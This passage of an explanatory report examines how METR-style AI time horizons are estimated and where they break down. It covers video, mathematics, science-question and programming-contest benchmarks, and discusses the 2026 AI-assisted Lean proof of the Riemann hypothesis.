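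Estimates of the 50% horizon vary much less. When METR fitted various other curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The estimates varied less for most other models because their horizons were not as close to the length of the longest tasks.

For benchmarks with only one overall score, the effect again depends on how high that score is. In the three-task example, Ord's constant-failure curve gives horizons of 4.6, 11 and 44 minutes for scores of 50%, 70% and 90%. The logistic curve gives 4, 13 and 76 minutes, so the horizons are close at the two lower scores, but the constant-failure horizon is much shorter at 90%.

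All the curves so far assume that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used METR's data to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. They found that it rose fairly steadily for most lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system that can do 3-minute software tasks therefore needs to improve only a little to do 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If tasks in other domains behave the same way, some of the fastest growth on benchmarks of short tasks may reflect small gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's result comes only from software tasks, so in other domains the range where difficulty barely rises may lie at different lengths or not exist.

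## Checking that longer tasks are harder for AI: the case of video understanding

The calculation in the previous section gives a time horizon for any set of scores and task lengths, even when length has no effect on the scores. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly at every length, no length gives a 50% success rate, but the formula still produces one because it uses an assumed slope. METR therefore checks that the success rate falls as tasks take humans longer before it reports a horizon.

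### The cut-off

METR's cut-off is a slope β below 0.25 for more than half of the models, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At exactly 0.25, a model that succeeds on half of one-minute tasks would succeed on 44% of two-minute tasks and 19% of one-hour tasks. At 0.6, the average on METR's software tasks, it would succeed on only about 3% of one-hour tasks.

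When the slope β is shallow, a small change in the score causes a large change in the horizon. Suppose a model's success rate on ten-minute tasks rises from 50% to 60%. Its horizon grows from 10 minutes to 16 minutes if β is 0.6, to 31 minutes if β is 0.25, and to 46 hours if β is 0.05.

METR could run this check only where it had results for each task or difficulty level. For OSWorld and WebArena (computer use), MATH (competition mathematics) and RLBench (robot arms), it had only overall scores, so it could not confirm that longer tasks in these benchmarks are harder for AI. Getting the detailed results was first on its list of future experiments. METR also left out a few models with weak slopes on benchmarks it kept, such as the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

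### How the video benchmarks failed

Longer videos were only moderately harder for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, although video understanding looks well suited to a time horizon because every video has a length. On Video-MME, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos of up to an hour, the model answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a drop of 14 points for videos dozens of times longer. METR extrapolated that the success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

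That figure changes drastically depending on whether the scores are corrected for lucky guesses. Video-MME questions have four options, and METR's usual correction for guessing lowers the two scores to 76% and 57%. If the typical lengths are one minute and 45 minutes, the corrected curve crosses 50% at about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the uncorrected curve at about 27 hours. METR gave no horizon for video and suggested that a plain percentage may be more informative in such cases.

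METR tested whether long videos seem easy because most of their footage is irrelevant to the question. It used CG-Bench, a benchmark whose creators marked the footage a viewer needs to see to answer each question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 48.7% of all 3,000 questions correctly, close to the 48.4% on the public leaderboard. Its success rate fell by 0.87 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. At a success rate near 50%, even a 2.1-point fall per doubling multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.09.

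METR found that video length barely affected success on LVBench, whose videos average about an hour. On LongVideoBench, with videos from 8 seconds to an hour, GPT-4o scored only 10% lower on the longest group than on the shortest, and models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

Newer models show a clearer decline on LongVideoBench. *HIMMEL* (2026), which proposes a method for processing long videos, lists scores for GPT-5.4 that fall from 87.3% on the shortest clips to 64.7% on videos of 10 to 60 minutes. Scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.5 model also fall by about 22 points. But the videos in the longest group are more than 100 times as long as those in the shortest, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of only about 1.2 each time video length doubles, which is still below METR's cut-off.

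### Why video length says little about difficulty

METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video. To answer "What colour was the car that the thief drove away in?", a viewer has to find one scene and look at the car, whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours. By contrast, software tasks that take people longer usually have more steps, each of which can go wrong.

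Video length is also a poor measure of how long a task takes a person. Someone with an ordinary video player can skip to the likely scene and finish the task without watching the whole film. METR suggested that measured human completion times might predict difficulty better, but it found no readily available data on them.

Some questions do not require the video. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 video benchmarks by giving AI models less than the full video. On 35 of them, methods given no frames scored within five percentage points of a model given the video, or beat it. These methods relied on the answer options, the wording of the question or the answers to similar questions.

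Song and colleagues also shuffled the video frames in 51 benchmarks that had passed most of their earlier tests. The models typically kept 96% of their accuracy. When they saw only one continuous tenth of each video, they kept 78%, although guessing would account for some of that. If a tenth of the video is usually enough, making the video longer does not necessarily make the question harder.

The way models receive video can further weaken the link between length and difficulty. Many receive a fixed number of still frames, so a longer video adds no input but widens the gaps between frames. Fifty frames from a ten-minute video are 12 seconds apart, and fifty from an hour are 72 seconds apart. Whether the wider gaps lower accuracy depends on how long the relevant event stays in view. Song and colleagues looked at 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. On 18, accuracy rose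 by at least five points when the model received more than 32 frames, and on nine it was still rising at 600 frames, the model's limit.

### From an hour of video to months

Benchmark videos have become much longer since METR's comparison. *EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the longest time span that each benchmark covers: three minutes for EgoSchema (2023), one hour for Video-MME, more than seven hours for LVBench and a week for EgoLife, a 2025 set of recordings by six people who wore cameras while living together. The EgoMonth benchmark itself covers up to 120 days of one person's life. These spans overstate the amount of video, because nobody recorded around the clock. EgoMonth's 20 participants contributed about 301 hours in total, or 15 hours each.

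At one frame per second, an hour of video produces 3,600 images, and the 52 hours that precede the latest questions about EgoLife produce about 187,000. In *EgoMemReason*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such dense sampling impractical for videos that last days because it exceeds the amount of input a model can accept.

The best systems on week-long video turn it into text and search the text. *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a video into clips of 10 to 30 seconds and has one model describe each clip in words. A decision model, which writes no text, then scores how relevant each description is to the question. A language model reads the 100 highest-scoring descriptions and answers. On EgoLifeQA, a set of questions about the EgoLife recordings, GPT-5 scored 48.6% when it saw evenly spaced frames and 75.2% with this search. Replacing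 GPT-5 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol raised the score only to 77.6%, so most of the gain came from finding the right clips.

The table gives recent scores on long-video benchmarks, most of them from Zhang and colleagues. The walking-tour result comes from *Perception Test 2025* (2026), which reports on a competition that included questions about hour-long walks through cities.

| Benchmark | Video behind a question | Score | Model used |
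|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, long videos | 30 to 60 minutes | 87.0% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| LVBench | About an hour on average | 78.4% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Walking tours | An hour or more | 78.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| EgoLifeQA | Up to 52 hours from one week | 77.6% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| EgoMemReason | Recordings from the same week | 44.4% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| MM-Lifelong | 24 to 106 hours on average | 46.8% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
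| EgoMonth | About 15 hours from 20 to 120 days | 71.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Scores do not fall steadily as the footage gets longer. MM-Lifelong has separate question sets for a day, a week and a month, with videos averaging 24, 52 and 106 hours. Zhang and colleagues' system, using a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 24.0% on the day set, 42.1% on the week set and 39.3% on the month set. The sets use different videos and questions, so these results don't show that longer videos are easier, only that other differences can outweigh length.

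The amount of text read during a search need not grow much either. Zhang and colleagues built a second version that first searches summaries of days, hours and three-minute windows, and goes through the rest of the video only if the answer seems doubtful. It had to read 26,700 tokens (word fragments) per question for EgoLife questions with less than 10 hours of preceding video, and 44,000 for those with more than 40 hours. For the simpler version, which rates every description, the amount rose from 250,000 to more than two million.

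People still do far better than AI on several of these benchmarks. On the walking tours, people scored 99.6%, where guessing gives about 20%, although the test had only 59 questions. On EgoMonth, three trained annotators who watched the full recordings averaged 94.2%. The newest models Chen and colleagues tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025, so the gap at the end of 2026 may be smaller.

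Even the human time behind the EgoMonth score is hard to define. Watching all 301 hours of video once works out to about 12.5 minutes for each of the 1,443 questions, but someone answering just one question might need to search 15 hours. Calculating a time horizon would require a rule for dividing the viewing time among the questions.

AI models sometimes outperform humans on video questions. Song and colleagues collected 840 of the hardest questions from 76 benchmarks, after removing those that their shortcut methods could answer. GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to zoom in and extract frames, scored 79.3%, compared with 55.0% for human volunteers. Two Claude models with the same kind of tools also beat the volunteers.

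### Benchmarks where length matters more

Benchmark designers can make video questions harder without making the videos longer. *Video-MME-v2* (Video-MME Team, 2026) has four linked questions about each video, and the videos average 10.4 minutes. Some groups of questions test one skill in several ways, while others follow a chain of reasoning in which answers after the first mistake earn nothing. Under this group scoring, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts 90.7. When each question was counted separately, Gemini 3 Pro got 66.1% right and the experts 94.9%.

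Length has a clearer effect when the question concerns something brief. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests whether models notice momentary events. Their average accuracy was 22% on clips of 10 to 20 seconds, 12% on videos of one to three minutes and 4% on longer videos. Between the first two groups, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.3 with each doubling of length, which is roughly METR's cut-off. They then triple for videos over three minutes. But these are averages over all models, and accuracy was also lower on clips under five seconds than on those of 10 to 20 seconds. With scores this low, any 50% horizon would again be an extrapolation.

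Asking a model when something happened may have a similar effect. All ten models in *OmniCompass* (2026) did worse on these questions with videos of at least five minutes than with videos under 90 seconds. The pattern was less consistent on other tasks. The long and short videos also differed in content, so length may not be the cause.

*DataVista* (2026) tests models on videos that present data. GPT-5 scored about 68% on videos of up to nine minutes and 59.4% on longer ones. Subtitles raised its score on the longer videos to 66.9% and cut the gap between the shortest and longest groups from 8.9 points to 1.4. GPT-5 evidently lost track of information in the longer videos that the subtitles could supply as text.

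EgoMemReason comes closest to making the number of steps grow with time. Its questions about the EgoLife recordings each draw on an average of 5.1 separate pieces of video, and a viewer would have to go back through 25.9 hours on average to find them all. For example, a question might ask for every place a bowl stood during the week. The best of the 17 systems that Wang and colleagues tested scored 39.6%, and accuracy fell as the evidence was spread over longer periods. Giving the models many more frames did not consistently help.

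Zhang and colleagues' system scored 77.6% on EgoLifeQA and 44.4% on EgoMemReason, using the same language model and the same week of recordings. Wang and colleagues say that a single moment or a stretch of under ten minutes is typically enough to answer an EgoLifeQA question. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, but the comparison supports METR's explanation that the number of steps matters more than the length of the video. A valid time horizon for video would therefore need questions that require more steps the longer they take humans to answer, and measurements of how long humans take.

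### Prices as a substitute for time

METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark of priced freelance software jobs by Miserendino and colleagues. Price is another possible substitute for human time, since clients usually pay more for more work. The result surprised METR because the jobs seemed to need much the same skills as the tasks in other realistic software benchmarks.

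METR gave no reason for the result. A job's price may also reflect how urgent it was or how few people could do it, which doesn't necessarily make it harder for AI. METR advised against calculating a "task value horizon" (the price at which a model succeeds half the time) and preferred to report the share of the money a model earns or its plain success rate.

Even the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

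### Equal ratios are not equal steps

Overall, METR's software tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found this in their October 2026 paper by estimating each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AI models. They modeled how difficulty changes with human time using a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, instead of the logistic model's straight line, and required only that the curve never fall. Where the curve is flat, knowing how long a task takes a person helps little in predicting whether an AI system will succeed.

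Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was an accident of the data by fitting the curve to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicting the results on the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 generation. The new horizons of some of these models fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

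Because of the flat stretch, a model with a 15-minute horizon on METR's chart is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. Most of the flat stretch lies between the horizons of GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes), so some of that tenfold growth required less improvement than it appears to on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI system an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with a correlation of 0.998. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks more closely than it tracks the length of task an AI system can do.

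The tasks in this analysis take people up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same trend for longer tasks, since difficulty could flatten again or rise more steeply. Their analysis predates the much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026, so it cannot show whether going from a 40-hour horizon to an 80-hour one is a small or a large step.

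## Measuring horizons in competition mathematics and science questions

Time horizons suit exam questions better than videos, because harder questions usually need more steps of reasoning and take people longer. METR's July 2025 comparison used MATH and Mock AIME for contest mathematics, and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. In spring 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on these questions, about the same as on software. Over the next year and a half, these tests became too easy for AI, which began to prove theorems that no person had proved. Nobody knows how long those proofs would take a person.

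### The three benchmarks in spring 2025

The MATH estimate has the weakest support. METR took the scores from a public leaderboard and left out systems that used code or other tools, because Kwa had timed himself on the problems without tools. The leaderboard gave only one percentage per model, so the horizons depend on the assumed slope of 0.6.

For Mock AIME, METR used question-by-question results for each model from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The link between human time and difficulty was about equally strong for weak and strong models, as it was on METR's software tasks, so the logistic curve describes these results reasonably well. The horizon doubled about every three months. METR calculated this from the time the trend line took to rise from nearly the shortest question to nearly the longest. On Kwa's scale that range is 5.6 doublings, which the best models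 would cover in about 17 months at this rate. METR thought missing results for models from early 2024 explained why the rougher estimate from overall AIME scores had grown faster.

GPQA Diamond gave a usable horizon only while models still got many questions wrong. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, did clearly worse on questions that had taken experts longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of spring 2025, did hardly any worse on them. As with video, a horizon means little when it is fitted to results that barely change with the time experts need.

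A hypothetical four-option test has 50 questions that take an expert 10 minutes and 50 that take 40 minutes. A model answers 44 of the short questions and 43 of the long ones correctly. After the correction for guessing, its 50% time horizon is about 38,000 hours, or 19 working years. If it had answered two fewer long questions correctly, its horizon would be about 16 hours. METR's cut-off would exclude the first result and narrowly keep the second.

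METR did not establish why the link disappeared. One possible cause is label noise, meaning questions whose official answer is wrong. A model that knows the subject well will fail mainly on these, and a wrong answer key is about as likely on a short question as on a long one. METR wanted to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers, to test whether label noise explained the long horizon and shallow slope of OpenAI's o3-mini. The benchmark is also small and its questions differ little in length, so a real effect of length would be hard to detect.

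### Tests that ran out of questions

The AIME reached its limit soon after METR's comparison. Its longest question counts as four hours, so it cannot measure a longer horizon. A model with a 50-minute horizon in spring 2025 needed 2.3 doublings to reach that limit, which takes seven months at one doubling every three months. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had answered every question of that year's AIME correctly without tools. A perfect score cannot be converted into a horizon, because in METR's formula a longer horizon always fits such a score better.

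The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder and is graded more strictly, since contestants must write full proofs. The world's best school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI's result was therefore a company claim, though other mathematicians could read the proofs.

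Six problems are far too few to estimate a horizon. If each counts as a 90-minute task, METR's formula with its assumed slope gives a horizon of 9.6 hours for a model that solves five problems and 3.3 hours for one that solves four. Allowing for contestants who fail would lengthen both horizons by an amount that depends on the choice of reference person.

FrontierMath, a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, stayed difficult for AI models for longer. In July 2025 METR named it as a candidate for future estimates because its ceiling was much higher than that of other question benchmarks. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% when Epoch released the tier that month. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a version that Epoch had corrected.

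To turn those scores into horizons, we need a human time for each problem. Epoch described the original FrontierMath problems as taking specialists hours or even days, and it intended Tier 4 to be harder. This is an impression rather than a measurement, so the table shows the horizons that METR's formula would give for three different human times, assuming all problems take equally long.

| Assumed human time per problem | 5% score, β = 0.6 | 97.6% score, β = 0.6 | 97.6% score, β = 1 |
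|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 minutes | 290 hours | 52 hours |
| 2 working days | 32 minutes | 1,160 hours | 210 hours |
| 1 working week | 80 minutes | 2,900 hours | 520 hours |

The September 2026 horizon could therefore be anywhere from just over a week of work to almost a year and a half. The doubling time over the 14 months is 1.3 months with β = 0.6 and 2.1 months with β = 1, whatever the assumed human time. Neither figure is very reliable, because the horizons at the start and end of the period lie far outside the assumed length of the problems, where METR would not calculate a trend, and the two scores come from different versions of the test.

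### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath problems all have known answers, so a researcher could in principle time people solving them. Epoch has also collected 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős as a test. Because these have no known answers, people can't be timed on them in the same way. An AI's score is the number it solves, and no formula converts that number into hours.

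METR's correction for people who fail shows why. The lower the share of people who succeed, the more hours of failed attempts it adds to the estimate of human time, and on an open problem, where nobody has succeeded, that estimate has no upper limit. Suppose 100 mathematicians have each spent 2,000 hours on a conjecture without proving it. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one proof. At 3%, the expected human time is about 65,000 hours, but a time ten times as long would also fit the same record of failure. A proof by an AI does not show how long a person would have needed.

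Measuring a horizon also requires a success rate, which announcements of solved problems can't provide because they leave out the failures. These announcements began in May 2026, when OpenAI said that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous problem.

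In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up", meaning that they predict an infinite speed. According to Scientific American, the company said it had certified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

There is a dispute over how much people directed that work. OpenAI credits its internal model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleges that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is right, part of the credit belongs to the people who found a promising approach, and choosing an approach can take much of the time on a research problem. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20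 November.

OpenAI released the largest batch on 6 October. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in it, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even if every result is correct, calculating a 50% horizon would also require knowing which problems the model failed to solve and estimating how long each problem would take a human.

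### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis partly avoids this selection problem, because people had named it as a test for AI long before an AI solved it. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The hypothesis implies a limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread.

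At least one failed attempt at this problem is on record. Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude did not succeed but found a partial result about the function's zeros, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined it, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version.

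On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a risk remains because Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.

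Volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with that risk within a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, then accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

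*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Older versions of two other checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, but a newer version of one of them accepted the proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the verdicts came from the checkers. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family.

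The evidence that the proof is correct is therefore very strong, but formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its conditions include an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize and that its rules date from before AI.

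### How much of the proof was the AI's work

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge gives both himself and Claude a large share of the credit. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the project to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of surprising advances. One was the length of a chain of mathematical transformations that replaces a calculus technique from a 1969 proof of a similar statement. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. His timeline runs from one of OpenAI's 6 October results to 16 November, so the final stretch took about six weeks.

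Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have solved the problem alone and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. The failed attempt in August fits this view but is weak evidence for it, because by November Claude could build on results from October and Alpöge was using an internal version of the model. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage says in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill at directing AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but he assumes both played a part.

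A time horizon describes what a system does without such help. Claude came closer to working alone in August, when Anthropic had it write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged it, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had already proved this theorem, so the task was to turn known arguments into code. An expert could at least estimate how long people would need for that, as METR's reviewers do for untimed software tasks. The Riemann proof is the more impressive achievement, but it is less useful for measuring a horizon.

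The length of the proof can't stand in for human time either. Alpöge first claimed that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the true length at 60,000 pages. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, other Anthropic staff used Claude to produce versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines of code, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The shorter one is less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, so an estimate of human time proportional to code length would have halved almost eight times in less than a week.

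Forecasters could not place the problem on such a scale either. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050, and that a panel of successful forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Just before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site, still pointed to about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many users there do not update their predictions often, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Still, people who had followed AI's progress in mathematics for months were wrong by years, which suggests that a trend on timed contest questions is of little help in predicting when a particular open problem will be solved.

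People also disagree about whether the task is finished. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, a Lean file is not enough. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has used three companies' AI tools to write an account of the ideas behind the proof. His version of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still leaves several intermediate results without a readable proof. Lean gives a clear rule for scoring success, but explaining the result to mathematicians would be a task of a different length, perhaps with a different outcome.

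A human completion time may still become available. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician who says he has worked on the hypothesis for more than a decade, released a 940-page draft proof, written without AI, on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has many problems. Persiflage, who stresses that he has never met Masullo, had heard of similarly sweeping claims from him since about 2017 and doubted them. If the draft proved correct, the successful attempt would have taken perhaps 20,000 working hours. METR's correction would then add the hours spent on failed attempts since 1859, which nobody recorded.

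## Measuring horizons in programming contests

Programming contests, like mathematics contests, set short problems with definite answers. Each problem defines the task completely, usually in a page or less. The contestant writes a short program from scratch, and the organisers' computer judges it by running it on hidden test cases. The program must give the right output every time and finish within a few seconds. A software engineer more often changes a large body of existing code, has to find out what the client wants, and may not learn for weeks whether the change works.

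*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about two strings of zeros and ones. The program has to find the smallest number of digits to change in the longer string so that the shorter one appears in it. The strings can have up to a million digits and the program has three seconds, but checking every position one by one could take hundreds of billions of comparisons. Most of the difficulty is in recognising that a standard technique, the fast Fourier transform, makes all the comparisons at once.

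### The LiveCodeBench estimate

METR based its July 2025 estimate on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new contest problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. It used problems dated from 1 November 2024 to 1 May 2025. Most LiveCodeBench problems come from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site.

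Kwa's times from his own interview practice were 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR spread the times at each level between half and twice these values, so easy problems ran from 4 to 16 minutes. It then fitted each model's horizon and slope to that model's success rates on the three levels.

LiveCodeBench was in the leading group of benchmarks, with horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Its longest problem counts as 80 minutes, so it could not measure the upper part of that range. METR warned that the times might be wrong if newer versions contained more problems from Codeforces, a contest site whose problems are much harder. The leaderboard began with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, although the larger Claude 3 Opus came out in the same month and would probably have done much better. Starting from a weak model makes the later growth look faster.

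### Why the slope is so steep

Success fell much more sharply with task length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's software tasks, for weak and strong models alike. METR calculated that the two slopes would be equal if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones. By Kwa's times, they take five times as long, which implies a slope of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.6 on the software tasks. A model that solves 90% of easy problems would solve 27% of hard ones at a slope of 1.4, and 69% at a slope of 0.6.

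METR suspects that hard contest problems are harder in ways other than taking longer. Results from Zheng and colleagues fit this view. Medallists from international contests sorted problems by the kind of thinking they require, and most models did well on those that call for known techniques or step-by-step derivation but badly on those that depend on one unexpected observation. In one such problem, two players take turns repainting a row of coloured cells, and the program must predict the winner. A solver who notices that a table of values for small cases starts to repeat every 34 entries can write the whole program in twenty lines. That solver may finish quickly, while others may never finish.

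The assumed times may also be wrong, and METR said it was not particularly confident in them. It thought a ratio of 40 was unlikely because a typical hard problem would then take more than five hours. But METR corrected its AIME times for people who fail, which made the hardest questions count as far longer, and it did not do the same for LiveCodeBench. If everyone solved the easy problems and only one person in eight solved the hard ones, that correction would raise the time for hard problems from 40 minutes to 320 and produce the ratio of 40. That success rate seems too low for LeetCode, whose problems serve as interview practice, but a smaller error of this kind could explain part of the slope.

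The steep slope is a problem when a benchmark has only an overall score, because METR's method then assumes a slope of 0.6. The table shows two invented models that follow a slope of 1.37. For simplicity, every problem has the typical length for its level, and each level has the same number of problems.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved (8 minutes) | 90% | 99% |
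| Medium problems solved (20 minutes) | 60% | 96% |
| Hard problems solved (40 minutes) | 27% | 85% |
| Overall score | 59% | 93% |
| Horizon from the three levels | 24 minutes | 97 minutes |
| Horizon from the overall score | 29 minutes | 7.8 hours |

The horizon grows fourfold when estimated from the detailed results and sixteenfold when estimated from the overall score. If the models came out a year apart, the doubling time would be six months using the detailed results and three months using the overall score. METR saw the same effect on LiveCodeBench, where the overall-score method gave OpenAI's o4-mini a much longer horizon than its results by difficulty level supported.

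This conclusion depends on Kwa's times. If hard problems did take 40 times as long as easy ones, 0.6 would be the right slope, and the later model's horizon would be more than 20 times the earlier one's.

### Ratings instead of minutes

Contest sites measure difficulty without using time. Codeforces rates contestants and problems on a single scale, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. A rating is therefore defined much like a time horizon, except that a problem's difficulty depends on who can solve it, not on how long they take. Under the standard Elo formula, a contestant rated 400 points above a problem has ten-to-one odds of solving it.

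Zheng and colleagues used this scale for 584 problems from Codeforces and two international competitions. They left out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to appear in training data. They called problems rated up to 2000 easy and estimated that a world-class contestant typically needs about 15 minutes to solve one. They called problems rated above 3000 hard, and more than 99.9% of participants cannot solve them.

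The strongest model in the June 2025 results was a version of o4-mini, with a rating of 2116, which placed it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. It solved 83% of the easy problems, 54% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rating of 992 and ranked slightly below the median contestant, even though it had the longest horizon in METR's March 2025 study of software tasks.

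A rating can rank AI systems against people even when nobody has timed the problems, and it accounts for people who fail, but it does not measure how many hours of work a system could do. To convert ratings into horizons, we need to know how quickly difficulty rises with the time people need. If that slope is 0.6, the 1,124-point gap between o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet corresponds to a horizon about 1,800 times as long, but if it is 1.37, the horizon is only about 26 times as long.

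Ratings depend on the test conditions too. Zheng and colleagues gave the models no external tools. Other reports had rated o4-mini above 2,700 with tools such as a web search, which might find a published solution. Measuring a rating also requires human opponents of similar strength, and by 2026 the best AI systems had hardly any.

### Contest results up to late 2026

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024. In 2025 it ranked behind only five of the 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

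In September 2025 AI systems attempted the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three have five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The best human team solved 11. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini model solved 10, a gold-medal performance.

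According to Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), an AI system outscored the best contestant at the IOI for the first time in August 2026. The system, which Ginsburg's team had specialised for contests, scored 535.4 out of 600 points under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The top human score was 498.27, as Global Times confirms in *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

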